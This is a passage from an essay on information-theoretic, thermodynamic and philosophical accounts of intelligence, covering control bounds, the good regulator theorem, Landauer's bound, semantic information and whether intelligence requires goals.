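Each bit of observation removes one bit of uncertainty. The physicist Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd of MIT proved a general version of this in 2000. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compared controllers that observe the system with controllers that act blindly. If X is the state before the action, X′ the state afterwards and C the action, then

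H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH(blind) + I(X;C)

The left side is the reduction in entropy. ΔH(blind) is the largest reduction that any fixed action could achieve from any starting distribution. For the turntable it is zero, because a turn rearranges the four directions without merging any of them.

Some systems lose entropy without any observation. When a ball settles at the bottom of a valley, the blind term accounts for the whole reduction. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, a guide to the theorem, compares earplugs with noise-cancelling headphones. Earplugs dampen every sound without measuring it, while the headphones measure the incoming sound and play its inverse.

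A later paper by Touchette and Lloyd, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, gives a short proof. Among the occasions when the controller chooses a given action, that action can lower the state's entropy by at most ΔH(blind). Averaged over the controller's choices, the entropy is H(X|C) before the action, so it is at least H(X|C) − ΔH(blind) afterwards. The entropy of the final state over all occasions cannot be lower than this average. Since the entropy started at H(X), it falls by at most H(X) − H(X|C) + ΔH(blind), where H(X) − H(X|C) is the mutual information.

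A controller often achieves less than the bound allows. If the turntable's sensor reports only whether the table faces north, it supplies 0.81 bits. The controller can then merge north with one of the other directions, but this removes only 0.5 bits of uncertainty and leaves 1.5. A controller can also use its information badly. In Touchette and Lloyd's example, a controller tries to centre an object using a sensor with random errors. If the errors vary as much as the object's position does, each reading supplies half a bit. Correcting by half the reading removes half a bit of uncertainty, but correcting by the full reading removes none, because it replaces the original uncertainty with the sensor's error.

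When a system keeps generating new uncertainty, the controller needs a steady supply of information. Touchette and Lloyd's example is the logistic map, a rule that turns each number x between 0 and 1 into the next:

next x = r x (1 − x)

With r = 3.7825, the sequence is chaotic, meaning that sequences with almost identical starting values soon become very different. In their simulation, a controller that made small changes to r held x near 0.7355 from step 50 to step 150, and the chaos returned as soon as the control stopped. If the uncertainty grows by at least λ bits per step whatever the controller does, ΔH(blind) is −λ. The controller then has to take in at least λ bits per step just to stop the uncertainty from growing.

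### One bit can be worth more than one bit

Touchette and Lloyd summarized their result by saying that each bit gathered reduces entropy by at most one bit more than control without observation could. This summary is easy to misread, because the reduction possible without observation is the maximum over all starting distributions, including ones more favourable than the actual one.

For example, suppose a sheep is equally likely to be in any of eight fields, four on each side of a river. A farmer can send a dog to one side, and if the sheep is there, the dog brings it to a pen. The uncertainty about the sheep's location starts at 3 bits. If the farmer picks a side blindly, the sheep ends up in the pen half the time and stays in one of four fields otherwise, which leaves 2 bits of uncertainty. If someone tells the farmer which side the sheep is on, the dog always brings it in and no uncertainty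 remains. Knowing the side, which is one bit of information, therefore removes two more bits of uncertainty than picking blindly does.

The bound still holds because it uses the most a blindly sent dog can remove from any starting distribution, which is 2.3 bits. The dog removes that much when the sheep is equally likely to be in each of five places, the pen and the four fields on the dog's side. Adding the farmer's one bit gives a limit of 3.3 bits, and the actual reduction is 3.

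The value of a bit also depends on which others the system has. In a game from *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, a computer secretly picks a random string of five bits and a player enters another. If the strings match, the computer outputs five zeros. Otherwise it outputs its own string. The player wants the output to be as predictable as possible. A player who sees none of the computer's string can reduce the output's entropy from 5 bits to 4.94, and seeing the first bit lowers it to 4.85. With four bits visible, the same strategy of guessing the rest leaves 2.83 bits of entropy, and seeing the fifth bit reduces it to zero.

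Having information also doesn't guarantee that the output becomes less random. A player who sees all five bits and always enters the opposite of each never matches the computer, so the output stays completely random. This player does worse than the best player who sees none of the bits, even though the string entered carries 5 bits of information about the computer's string.

### Entropy and value

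A controller that always leaves the turntable facing south removes as much entropy as one that always leaves it facing north, even if the goal was north. Touchette and Lloyd accept that limiting entropy is only a prerequisite for control. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis from entropy to a wider class of cost functions. This helps when someone can specify the cost function, which the mathematics doesn't provide.

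Some goals require high entropy. A dealer shuffles cards so that nobody can predict their order, and can do this without looking at them. The bound gives no minimum amount of information for a goal like this, because the dealer isn't trying to reduce uncertainty.

### Wentworth's question

John Wentworth, an independent researcher on AI alignment, asked on the forum LessWrong how many bits of optimization one bit of observation can unlock. He measured optimization by giving the system a randomly chosen goal and asking how much the outcome reveals about which goal it was:

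optimization = max I(goal; outcome)

The maximum is over all the ways the system could choose its actions. If a controller sees the turntable's exact direction and can turn it to whichever of the four directions someone requests, it scores 2 bits. A controller that always turns it north scores zero, even though it leaves no uncertainty about the final direction. Unlike entropy reduction, Wentworth's measure therefore depends on whether the system can serve different goals.

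Wentworth conjectured that observing n more bits could add at most n bits of optimization, then found a counterexample with help from others' suggestions. In the counterexample, a channel that can carry a million bits opens only with a 50-bit password. A system that has to guess the password gets about a billionth of a bit through on average. Observing the password lets it send the full million, so 50 bits of observation add about a million bits of optimization.

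Observing a single bit can greatly increase how much an agent achieves. Suppose a 1,000-bit message gets through only if its last bit matches another bit. A sender who can't see that other bit loses half the messages and conveys about 500 bits on average, while one who can see it conveys 999. The gain grows without limit as messages get longer, so dr s (2023), in *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, concludes that one bit of observation can yield "arbitrarily many" bits of optimization.

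Wentworth expects that observing one bit can do little more than double what a system could already achieve, because a system that can't observe the bit can still guess it and be right about half the time. The limit must also include a small extra term, since in the simplest cases one bit raises the score from zero to one. Wentworth argues for this limit but doesn't prove it.

These examples don't contradict the Touchette-Lloyd bound, which measures how uncertain the outcome is rather than how many different outcomes the system can choose. But they show that counting bits is a poor way to judge how useful a system's discrimination is. For example, a camera that records a million pixels of the room may be less useful than a note with the 50-bit password on it.

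### The good regulator theorem

A regulator could share information with a system without having what we would call a model of it. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, claimed to show that a model is necessary for good regulation. In their setting, a regulator responds to a system's state, and the state and response together determine an outcome. The most successful regulator minimizes the outcome's entropy.

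They prove a weaker claim than the one in the title. In the simplest of the most successful regulators, each state of the system always produces the same response. Suppose a regulator sometimes produced outcome A and sometimes outcome B when the system was in the same state. It could lower the entropy of the outcomes by always producing whichever of the two was more common overall, so it can't have been one of the most successful. One of the most successful regulators might still switch between two responses that lead to the same outcome, but the switching achieves nothing, so the simplest one doesn't do it.

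Such a regulator turns the turntable 0 degrees when it starts at north, 270 at east, 180 at south and 90 at west. Conant and Ashby's "model" is this rule, which assigns a response to each state.

The good regulator theorem doesn't prove that any successful controller, including a brain, must contain an internal picture of its surroundings, though people often cite it as proof. The regulator in the theorem responds directly to the system's state, so it has nothing to reconstruct. If one response works best in every state, the simplest regulator always gives that response, and its "model" contains no information about the system. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth says that the original paper may have the most misleading title and summary he has seen in mathematics. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* says that the original paper doesn't clearly state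 what it shows.

Wentworth also proposed a version in which the regulator does need a model. The regulator has to store what it needs from its observations in as little memory as possible, before it finds out which task it has to perform. If the possible tasks are varied enough, the regulator makes the best use of a small memory by storing two observations differently exactly when they imply different probabilities for the state of the system. For example, a farmer may take weather readings today without knowing whether tomorrow's decision will be about harvesting, watering or protecting fruit from frost. The farmer does best to write down the chances of rain and frost.

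I find this the most helpful of these theorems for comparing the two accounts. The turntable's controller needs only enough information for one task, and a thermostat needs to detect only whether the room is too cold. A system that must be ready for many goals needs a summary that would be useful for almost any of them. The weather-forecasting program produces something close to such a summary but has no use for it.

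Researchers have built many artificial creatures that perform tasks with no apparent model. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) show that an observer can still interpret any agent that succeeds at regulation as having a model of its environment. The model may be trivial, and it depends on the observer's interpretation, much as goals do in Dennett's intentional stance.

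### Hochberg's theory of intelligences

Some definitions of intelligence require both telling differences apart and having a goal. The evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg describes intelligence as "the resolution of uncertainty producing a result or goal". In *A Theory of Intelligences* (2024), he compares it to a calculus that differentiates, correlates and integrates information. An intelligent system takes its data apart, works out how the parts relate and assembles them into something that serves the goal.

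He divides this work into solving and planning. Solving means resolving the uncertainty at one step, such as a single move in chess. Planning means choosing a good sequence of steps. In a later version of *A Theory of Intelligences*, the main expressions are

solving = (1/N) Σ R × (information gained / information available)

planning = average information available per step on the chosen route / average on the best route

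intelligence = solving × (α + β × planning)

N is the number of steps, and R is how much the information at each step contributes to completing the goal. The constants α and β add up to 1 and set how much planning matters.

Suppose a detective follows four leads that each offer 2 bits of relevant information, with R = 1 throughout. She gets all the information from two leads and half from the other two, so her solving score is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4, or 0.75. If the best four leads would have offered 2.5 bits each, her planning score is 2/2.5, or 0.8. With α and β both at 0.5, her intelligence on this case is 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68. A detective who chose perfect leads but learned nothing from them would score zero, because the planning score only multiplies the solving score.

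Hochberg also adjusts the score for difficulty:

difficulty = complexity of the goal / expected ability

adjusted intelligence = difficulty × intelligence / expected ability

The goal's complexity is the information needed to complete it by the best route, which is 10 bits here. If the detective's expected ability is 5, the difficulty is 2 and her adjusted score is 0.27. A colleague with an expected ability of 10 who did the same work would score 0.07. Expected ability enters the calculation twice, so halving it quadruples the score for the same work. The adjusted score works more like a golf handicap than a measure of intelligence, because it rewards a system for doing better than expected. Hochberg admits that expected ability is hard, perhaps impossible, to estimate for a particular agent.

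R and the information gained both depend on what is useful for the goal, so none of these quantities has a value without one. But Hochberg defines goals broadly. He also counts results that a system produces merely by reacting, and he treats minerals that form a regular crystal as a very basic case of intelligence. The forecasting program would qualify too, with the forecast as its result. His theory needs an outcome by which to judge information, but the system doesn't have to pursue it.

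### Which account depends on the other

Pursuing a goal requires discrimination when a system must bring about a particular outcome despite disturbances that it can't foresee and no fixed response can handle. Systems that don't meet all of these conditions can do without it. A street lamp on a timer comes on at nightfall without sensing the dark, because its designer knew when night would come. A tortoise's shell protects it without identifying the attacker, and a ball rolls to the bottom of a valley without measuring anything. Most people would hesitate to call any of these intelligent, so these examples are weak evidence that an intelligent system could manage without telling things apart.

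The theorems don't support the reverse claim that discrimination produces a goal. Suppose someone disconnects the turntable's motor and connects a recorder to the sensor. The recorder receives the same 2 bits as the controller did and distinguishes all four directions, but it doesn't move the table. With the motor reconnected, one wiring always turns the table to north and another always turns it to south. The sensor supplies the same information in all three cases, so that information can't determine the goal.

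The distinctions a system makes often suggest its goal, but they don't determine it. Some cells in a frog's eye respond strongly to small dark spots that move, which suits an animal that eats flies. The same cells would be just as useful to an animal that needed to avoid being stung by flies.

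## Energy costs and thermodynamic definitions

The theorems about control give the number of bits a system needs, but not the energy needed to obtain and store them. Every sensor and memory uses energy, and physics sets a minimum for some of their operations. Several recent definitions of intelligence start from that minimum and compare what a system knows or achieves with the energy or information it uses up.

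### Landauer's bound

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information must release heat. Imagine a memory that stores one bit as a single gas molecule in either the left or the right half of a box. To erase the bit, a machine has to bring the molecule to the left half without knowing where it started. Two possible states become one, so the memory's entropy falls by one bit. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy by taking up heat:

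heat ≥ kT ln 2 for each erased bit

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. Erasing a gigabyte at this minimum would take about as much energy as lifting a one-milligram grain of sand by two thousandths of a millimetre. In 2012 Antoine Bérut and colleagues erased a bit stored in the position of a tiny glass bead, which a laser trap could hold in either of two places. The heat released fell towards the limit as they erased the bit more slowly.

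The minimum energy needed to erase a memory depends on how uncertain its content was. If nine memories in ten hold a 0, each has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, and erasing it can take as little as 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Telling things apart need not use any energy by itself, because copying a reading into a blank memory merges no states. But a system with limited memory has to erase old readings to make room for new ones, so in the long run it needs energy to keep recording.

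### Memory that doesn't predict

*The thermodynamics of prediction* (Still, Sivak and colleagues, 2012) reports that some memories waste more energy than others. It models a system, such as a protein in a cell, that responds to a changing signal while in contact with surroundings at a fixed temperature. In each time step, the signal first changes while the system stays in its old state, and this change does work on the system. The system then adjusts to the new signal and exchanges heat with its surroundings.

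The system's state s carries information about the present value of the signal x, and perhaps also about the next one. The work dissipated while the signal changes, meaning work that nothing can recover later, is on average

dissipated work = kT ln 2 × [ I(s now; x now) − I(s now; x next) ]

The first term is what the system remembers and the second is what it can predict. Still and colleagues call the difference "useless nostalgia".

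Suppose a signal is either on or off, has a one in ten chance of switching at each step, and is always matched by the system's state. That state carries 1 bit of information about the present signal, which gives 0.53 bits about the next one. The other 0.47 bits account for an energy loss of 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per step at 300 kelvin. If a coin toss decided the signal at every step, the whole bit would be useless for prediction. The loss would be zero if the signal strictly alternated, because the present state would then predict the next signal perfectly.

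In the proof, the energy terms cancel because the system's energy changes by exactly the work done on it when the signal changes. This leaves only the change in how closely the system's state fits the signal. The system can lose more energy while it adjusts, so the total nostalgia is only a lower limit on dissipation over the whole process. Still and colleagues also add the total nostalgia to Landauer's bound, so a device that keeps a memory of its surroundings can approach the minimum energy needed for erasure only if the memory is as predictive as possible.

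This partly explains why a system should predict. A system that has to remember something wastes less energy if its memory is predictive. But the theorem gives no reason to have a memory in the first place, because a stone that doesn't respond to the signal also has no nostalgia (stored information that doesn't help predict the future). The energy saved also doesn't depend on what the bits are about, so a hare saves as much by predicting the movement of the grass as by predicting the same number of bits about the fox.

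The theorem assumes that the system doesn't affect the signal, so it doesn't cover a controller that changes what it will sense next. According to *Prediction and Power in Molecular Sensors* (2017), the proof also requires that the system's free energy (the energy available for work) never rise while the system adjusts. That may not hold for a sensor that burns its own fuel. The review *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (2019) explains that once a system reaches a steady state, its nostalgia equals its learning rate. In the example, the system loses 0.47 bits of information about the signal each time the signal may switch, and regains them by responding.

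Predicting further ahead can take more energy, so efficient systems don't always predict best. *Prediction and Dissipation in Biochemical Sensing* (2013) reports calculations for a receptor that follows a chemical signal that rises and falls regularly. To predict the near future, the receptor should respond as fast as possible. To predict three-eighths of a cycle ahead, it did best when its response speed matched the signal's frequency, which was also the speed at which it dissipated the most energy.

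Still and colleagues cite motor proteins as evidence that efficiency matters in biology, because some come close to the greatest force their fuel could supply. This fits their theorem, but it doesn't show that prediction makes the proteins efficient.

### Information that matters for survival

*Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) defines semantic information as the part of a system's information about its environment that the system needs to continue existing. The test is to scramble the system's information about its environment, let time pass, and measure how much its survival suffers.

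Some birds hide food and remember where they put it. If an experimenter moves them at random to other forests, their memories no longer match the hiding places and more of them die within a year. Moving rocks between fields doesn't make them more likely to crumble. A hurricane is a harder case, because it keeps itself going with energy from the warm sea. But it doesn't need information about where that energy is, so if it were moved to another stretch of warm sea under cool air, it would be in much the same condition an hour later.

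To measure survival, Kolchinsky and Wolpert use the system's entropy at some later time, with a minus sign:

viability = −H(system's later state)

By one estimate, only about one in 2^(46 million) possible arrangements of a bacterium's atoms is alive. So if we are very uncertain about how the atoms are arranged, the bacterium is probably dead. The value of the information is the viability when everything is intact minus the viability after the information is scrambled.

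Kolchinsky and Wolpert also scramble selectively, making the system unable to tell certain states of the environment apart, because scrambling everything at once doesn't show which bits mattered. The semantic information is the smallest amount of information the system can keep with its viability unchanged.

In their simulation, an agent stands in the middle of a row of five places, one of which contains food. The agent knows which one, so it has log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits of information. But it can eat at once if the food is in any of the middle three places, so it only needs to know whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or in between. That takes 1.37 bits, and the other 0.95 bits make no difference. Scrambling all the information lowers the agent's viability by 22.1 bits, because a starving agent ends up in one of a great many dead states.

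The ratio of the information's benefit to the minimum energy it could have required is 22.1/2.32, or 9.5. The benefit can be far larger. If a hamburger containing a million joules is in one of two places and there is time to try only one, knowing which place to try provides an extra 500,000 joules on average. The minimum energy required for that bit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, applied the idea to a simulated forager that moves around a plane and turns towards any food it senses. They made its aim less accurate across 200 noise levels and measured how long it lived in 10,000 runs at each level. Small errors hardly affected the forager's expected lifetime, but beyond a threshold it dropped sharply.

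The forager can pick up anything within a certain radius, so it doesn't need perfect aim. If its sensor reaches ten times as far as that radius, it can be off by up to about 6 degrees and still not miss. That precision takes about 5 bits of information about direction, and more bits don't help. The review *The Physics of Life* (2025) also describes work on a flow reactor and a proposal to use synthetic cells. A real hare would be much harder to study, because someone would have to scramble what it knows about foxes without harming it in any other way.

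### Whether survival is a goal

Kolchinsky and Wolpert call self-maintenance an "intrinsic goal", one that no outside scientist assigns, but they also say the scientist chooses the function that measures viability. Sowinski and colleagues, who measured viability by expected lifetime instead of entropy, describe it as coming from within the system. Both descriptions are partly right. A forager's dynamics determine how long it lasts, but they don't make a long lifetime the standard for judging its information.

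Kolchinsky and Wolpert defend the choice of viability by arguing that a system has to exist to achieve almost any other goal, and that viability makes sense for every physical system, including a rock or a galaxy. The guided missile is a difficult case because its information about the aircraft leads to its destruction. Scrambling that information would probably make the missile last longer, which would give the information negative value. Kolchinsky and Wolpert take negative value as a sign that a system misrepresents the world. This interpretation fits their example of a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it, but it doesn't fit the missile, whose information about the aircraft's position is correct.

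Entropy also measures order rather than identity. As Kolchinsky and Wolpert point out, a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so a person who turned into a rhinoceros would lose little viability by this measure.

The weather-forecasting program shows that surviving is different from having survival as a goal. If someone scrambles its readings, the computer will still be running an hour later. Over ten years, however, the owners may well replace a program whose forecasts are worthless. Its information about the weather then helps it survive, and so counts as semantic information on that timescale. But the program did nothing to bring this about, and it would run in the same way if its owners kept every program forever.

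Survival in this theory is therefore a physical fact used as a standard of success, and a system can survive without pursuing survival. Scrambling a system's information doesn't show whether it would find a way round an obstacle, as William James required. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that a system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a large amount of semantic information, so the program could become an agent because its owners care about the weather.

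### Work per unit of information

*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, a preprint by Peter Fagan of the University of Edinburgh, looks at a system's effects on the world instead of its survival. Its basic measure is

intelligence = causal work / information irreversibly processed

The denominator counts the distinctions that the system destroys, for example by overwriting a memory, in nats. (One nat is 1.44 bits.) For the numerator, Fagan compares what happens around the system with what would have happened if a passive object had been in its place:

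causal work = work the system puts in − change it causes in the surroundings' free energy

This equals the extra free energy that the surroundings use up because of the system. If the system triggers an avalanche, all the free energy used up in the slide counts, but none of it counts if the system only watches, since the avalanche would have happened anyway.

Fagan counts these later effects because a small action can have large consequences. But this also credits a simple trigger with everything it sets off. A switch that erases one bit and empties a reservoir holding 10¹² joules would score over 10¹² joules per nat.

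In the second version, an operator selects the causal work relevant to a chosen goal, and the denominator stays the same. Suppose three people each irreversibly process 1,000 nats, far fewer than a real person would, and each has a stack of logs containing 150 megajoules. The first burns the logs to cook dinner, and 15 megajoules reach the pot. The second burns them in a field. The third puts out a fire that would have burned the whole stack.

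| Person | Causal work | Score per nat | Score per nat for the goal of cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooks over the logs | 150 MJ | 150 kJ | 15 kJ |
| Burns them in a field | 150 MJ | 150 kJ | 0 |
| Puts out the fire | −150 MJ | −150 kJ | 0 |

The plain ratio gives cooking and vandalism the same score. They get different scores once the measure includes a goal, although the two people's information processing is unchanged. Fagan refers to "externally specified goals", so neither version requires the system to have its own goal. He first introduces the plain ratio as a measure of goal-directed work, but its formula contains no goal, and he later treats the goal-directed version as a separate, subsidiary measure.

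Much intelligent work preserves free energy, but the plain measure of causal work gives higher scores for using it up. The person who puts out the fire therefore scores negatively. If a machine puts 100 joules into charging a battery and the battery stores 90, its causal work is only the 10 joules it wasted. Choosing a goal may not fix this. An operator that selects part of the causal work can exclude the firefighter's negative score, but it would have to reverse the sign for saving the logs to count as positive.

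The forecasting program's score depends on how people use its forecasts. If a harbour master keeps ships in port because of a forecast, the score includes the fuel those ships don't burn. If nobody reads the forecast, the same computation has almost no effect beyond the computer's waste heat.

Fagan derives a generalized form of Landauer's bound, in which erasure can dissipate a conserved quantity such as angular momentum instead of heat. The derivation assumes that each memory state is stable and separated from the others by a barrier, and that changes happen slowly. The intelligence ratio, work divided by the number of distinctions destroyed, is a definition. Landauer's principle sets the minimum dissipation for destroying a distinction, but it doesn't establish that this ratio measures intelligence. Applying the ratio to a real brain would also require estimating what would have happened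 if the brain had done nothing.

### Useful structure and other measures

*Intelligence as Useful Structure*, a preprint by Boris Djordjevic, puts what the system has learned in the numerator instead of its effects on the world. Useful structure is the information that the system's internal state M provides about the future conditions Z that matter to it, beyond what its recent history of observations H already provides:

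useful structure = I(M; Z | H)

efficiency = gain in useful structure / dissipated work

A switch on a dam scores nothing here unless its state carries information about something that matters.

Djordjevic illustrates the measure with a task in which one hidden bit determines the right action and a second bit is irrelevant. One learner stores only the relevant bit, another stores a table of all four combinations, and a third stores only the irrelevant bit. Each has eight trials. Adaptive reach is the average probability of success across a range of environments, here 1,000 simulated ones with one to four irrelevant bits.

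| Learner | Bits stored | Useful bits | Energy (units of kT ln 2) | Efficiency | Adaptive reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 1 | 1 | 16 | 0.063 | 1.00 |
| Table | 2 | 1 | 24 | 0.042 | 0.54 |
| Irrelevant bit | 1 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

The rule and the table both give the right action every time in training, but the table does much worse in the other environments. The count of useful bits is exact, but the energy figures are calculated from assumptions rather than measured. Djordjevic assumes that the table needs three erasures per trial and the other learners two, and that each erasure uses Landauer's minimum energy. The rule's 50 per cent advantage in efficiency over the table follows directly from the assumed numbers of erasures.

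The theory takes the criterion for usefulness as an input. It might be survival for an organism, or any goal that people set for a machine. Djordjevic says explicitly that physics alone doesn't supply this criterion, which makes the role of the goal clearer here than in the theory of semantic information. He also warns that efficiency measures only learning. A trained system that has stopped learning has an efficiency of zero, however capable it is, so he reports useful structure, efficiency and adaptive reach separately.

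Djordjevic proposes to test the idea by training different networks on the same hardware and checking whether useful structure predicts success on new tasks better than size or energy use does. Size will be a hard predictor to beat, judging by how closely the number of parameters tracks compression in language models. Djordjevic declares that he founded 199 Biotechnologies, which develops AI infrastructure tools, and that the company had no role in the work.

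Other recent measures also divide by energy or power, or invert the ratio. In Djordjevic's summary, Takahashi and Hayashi measure either the structure a system learns per joule or its empowerment per joule. Perrier's watts per intelligence starts from an existing score of behaviour and uses theoretical lower limits on energy. Intelligence per watt, a Stanford benchmark, compares AI models that run on local devices. It is the most practical of these measures, but it doesn't estimate useful structure.

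Most of these recent proposals are preprints, while the papers on prediction and semantic information appeared in journals. The recent proposals are also open to Legg and Hutter's objection to dividing by resources. Measuring performance per joule helps someone choose a model for a phone, but by that measure a pocket calculator could outscore a mathematician at arithmetic. Djordjevic avoids this result by treating capability and efficiency separately.

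### Norton's objection

John Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, thinks it is a mistake to link information and heat. The formula for entropy in information theory also appears in thermodynamics, multiplied by Boltzmann's constant, but Norton (2026) argues in *Claims that information is fundamental are mistaken* that it only measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. Means and variances also appear in many sciences, and nobody concludes that those sciences share a foundation.

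Norton argues that probability means different things for a free gas molecule and for the molecule in a one-molecule memory. The free molecule visits both halves of its box, and its probability of being on the left is the share of time it spends there. The molecule in the memory must stay on one side, or the memory would be useless, so a probability of 1/2 describes only our ignorance of which side it is on.

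He also criticizes the best-known use of Landauer's bound, which is to explain why Maxwell's demon fails. The demon is an imaginary device that sorts molecules and so lowers the entropy of a gas without raising entropy elsewhere. Leo Szilard held that the demon must raise entropy when it measures where a molecule is, while Landauer's followers hold that it must do so when it erases its memory. But some demons have no obvious memory, such as a spring-loaded trapdoor that only fast molecules can push open. The trapdoor fails because its own heat makes it flap and let molecules through in both directions.

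According to Norton, suppressing such fluctuations creates much more entropy than erasing the information does. To make one step of a molecular process 20 times as likely to finish as to slip back, a device has to create k ln 20, or about 3k, of entropy. Erasing a bit requires only k ln 2, or about 0.69k, and a demon needs many steps.

Landauer's bound is only a minimum, so this extra energy use is consistent with it. But the extra use means the bound can be a poor guide to how much energy a molecular device will actually need, which counts against using the bound as the energy of each erasure, as Djordjevic does in his example.

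The objection about probabilities is harder to settle. Norton relies on Liouville's theorem, which implies that a closed system can't squeeze a range of possible detailed states into a smaller one, but a defender of the bound can use the same theorem. If one fixed procedure moves the molecule to the left from either side, the number of possible states of the memory halves, so the number for the surroundings must double. Norton could answer that in any single erasure the molecule was on only one side, so the doubling exists only in a description of many erasures. But the thermodynamic measures need only a bound on the average heat of many erasures. Fagan claims only that one can relate information and entropy production at a suitable level of description, not that they are the same thing.

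If Norton is right, Fagan would lose his reason for treating his denominator as a physical energy requirement, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert would lose their comparison between the value of a bit and the energy it requires. The central idea of semantic information would still hold, because Sowinski and colleagues found their threshold by making a forager's aim less accurate and measuring how long it survived, and neither step depends on the energy needed to erase a bit.

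## Whether something can be intelligent without goals

None of the thermodynamic definitions requires a system to pursue goals itself, as the strict goal account does. Opponents of that account can argue from two premises:

- A system can understand something completely while preferring no outcome to any other.
- Understanding of that kind is intelligence.

If understanding doesn't need preferences and is enough for intelligence, then something can be intelligent without goals. Anyone who disagrees has to show that one of these premises is false.

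The claim that understanding is enough for intelligence fits how we talk about people. Suppose an astronomer who can explain and predict eclipses suffers a brain injury that takes away all her drive. She still follows everything her colleagues tell her, but she no longer cares how anything turns out. If she recovered a year later, we would say she had regained her interest, not her intelligence. A defender of the goal account can answer that she learned astronomy only because she had goals at the time. That is probably true, but how she came to understand eclipses is a separate question from what understanding them consists of.

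### The Weather Watchers

In *Mental Reality* (1994), the philosopher Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, creatures that are rooted to the ground and take a deep interest in the local weather. They have sensations, thoughts and feelings, but they can't move or make a sound, and they have no disposition to act in any way.

The Watchers seem intelligent, at least if their thoughts about clouds and wind are good ones. But Strawson gave them desires, so they don't show that understanding can exist without preference. A Watcher may hope for sun all morning and feel disappointed when it rains. Strawson argued that wanting something differs from being disposed to act. His creatures therefore count against the strict goal account, which requires pursuit, but not against a weaker version that requires only preference.

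Philosophers disagree about whether such creatures could want anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that desires are dispositions to act. In its more careful form, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. On this theory, the Watchers would have no desires. But the theory has trouble explaining desires that no action could satisfy, such as wishing one had never been born.

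*Whimsical Desires* (Milligan, 2007) explains why saying that the Watchers would act if they could doesn't save the theory. A disposition shows itself under certain conditions, as when a glass breaks when dropped. If any conditions are allowed, everyone already has a disposition to create universes, which would show itself if they turned into a god. Strawson therefore rules out conditions that turn a thing into an agent. A paralysed person passes this test because she is already an agent and would move if her body let her, but a Watcher fails it because it was never an agent.

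A similar theory of belief is a bigger problem for the idea of understanding without preference because, if correct, it makes such understanding impossible by definition. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Stalnaker's version, in which to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. A creature without desires has nothing to satisfy, so no way of acting could show what it believes.

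*A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2000) proposes that belief also includes dispositions to think and feel. A Watcher could then count as believing that rain is coming if it would be surprised by sunshine, or if it would infer that the ground will soon be wet. This seems closer to what we mean by belief, since most of what people believe about distant galaxies affects their thoughts far more than their actions.

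Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, accepts Strawson's point about action but denies that desire requires feeling. He imagines "Disaffected Weather Watchers", who have lost the capacity for pleasure and displeasure. They still set standards for the weather and notice whether it meets them, and Roughley thinks that to want something is to set such a standard. He also argues that wanting depends on belief, because nobody can want rain without some idea of what it would be for rain to fall. He says that belief arguably doesn't depend on wanting.

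If Roughley is right, one could take away the standards too, leaving a Watcher that knows a storm is coming and why, but has no attitude toward whether it comes. I see no contradiction in this, although someone who accepts Stalnaker's theory would deny that the Watcher still knows anything.

### The pure predictor

A pure predictor is a less fanciful example, because it doesn't need an inner life. It takes in a stream of observations and assigns a probability to each possible next one, and its output doesn't affect later observations. The weather-forecasting program is close to this as long as nobody acts on its forecasts.

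In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) hold that intelligence requires motivation, but they agree that a pure predictor doesn't rank outcomes as good or bad. It ranks them by probability, so a program can give rain a probability of 90 per cent without preferring rain.

They do doubt that such a system understands causes, because they think that requires acting and seeing what changes. For example, suppose a storm follows on 80 per cent of the days when a barometer's needle falls, but on only 10 per cent of days overall. If someone pushes the needle down by hand on a randomly chosen day, the chance of a storm is still 10 per cent, but a predictor with data only from untouched barometers will put it at 80 per cent.

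However, the predictor doesn't have to push the needle itself. If its observations include reports of people pushing needles and of the weather that followed, it can learn the difference, and must do so to predict well. Astronomers understand what causes eclipses although nobody has ever moved the Moon. Understanding causes therefore takes suitable evidence, or sound assumptions about how the world works, but the evidence needn't come from one's own actions.

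### The claim that intelligence requires motivation

Ma and Narayanan define intelligence by four properties: motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of causality and learning from experience. They compare these with five established definitions, including Legg and Hutter's and Chollet's, and argue that a system with all four properties would satisfy all five.

This shows at most that the four properties together are enough for intelligence, not that each is necessary. Ma and Narayanan add that prediction alone satisfies none of the five definitions, but that depends on which definitions they chose. Legg and Hutter's definition mentions goals, and another refers to acting "purposefully". The other three count as involving motivation because Ma and Narayanan treat activities such as solving problems, overcoming obstacles and learning from experience as directed at goals. The definition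 in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, which requires only that a system produce further examples of a concept, would have given a different result.

They also argue directly that working towards a goal requires ranking some perceptions as better than others. This is right about systems that choose between actions, but a pure predictor doesn't choose actions.

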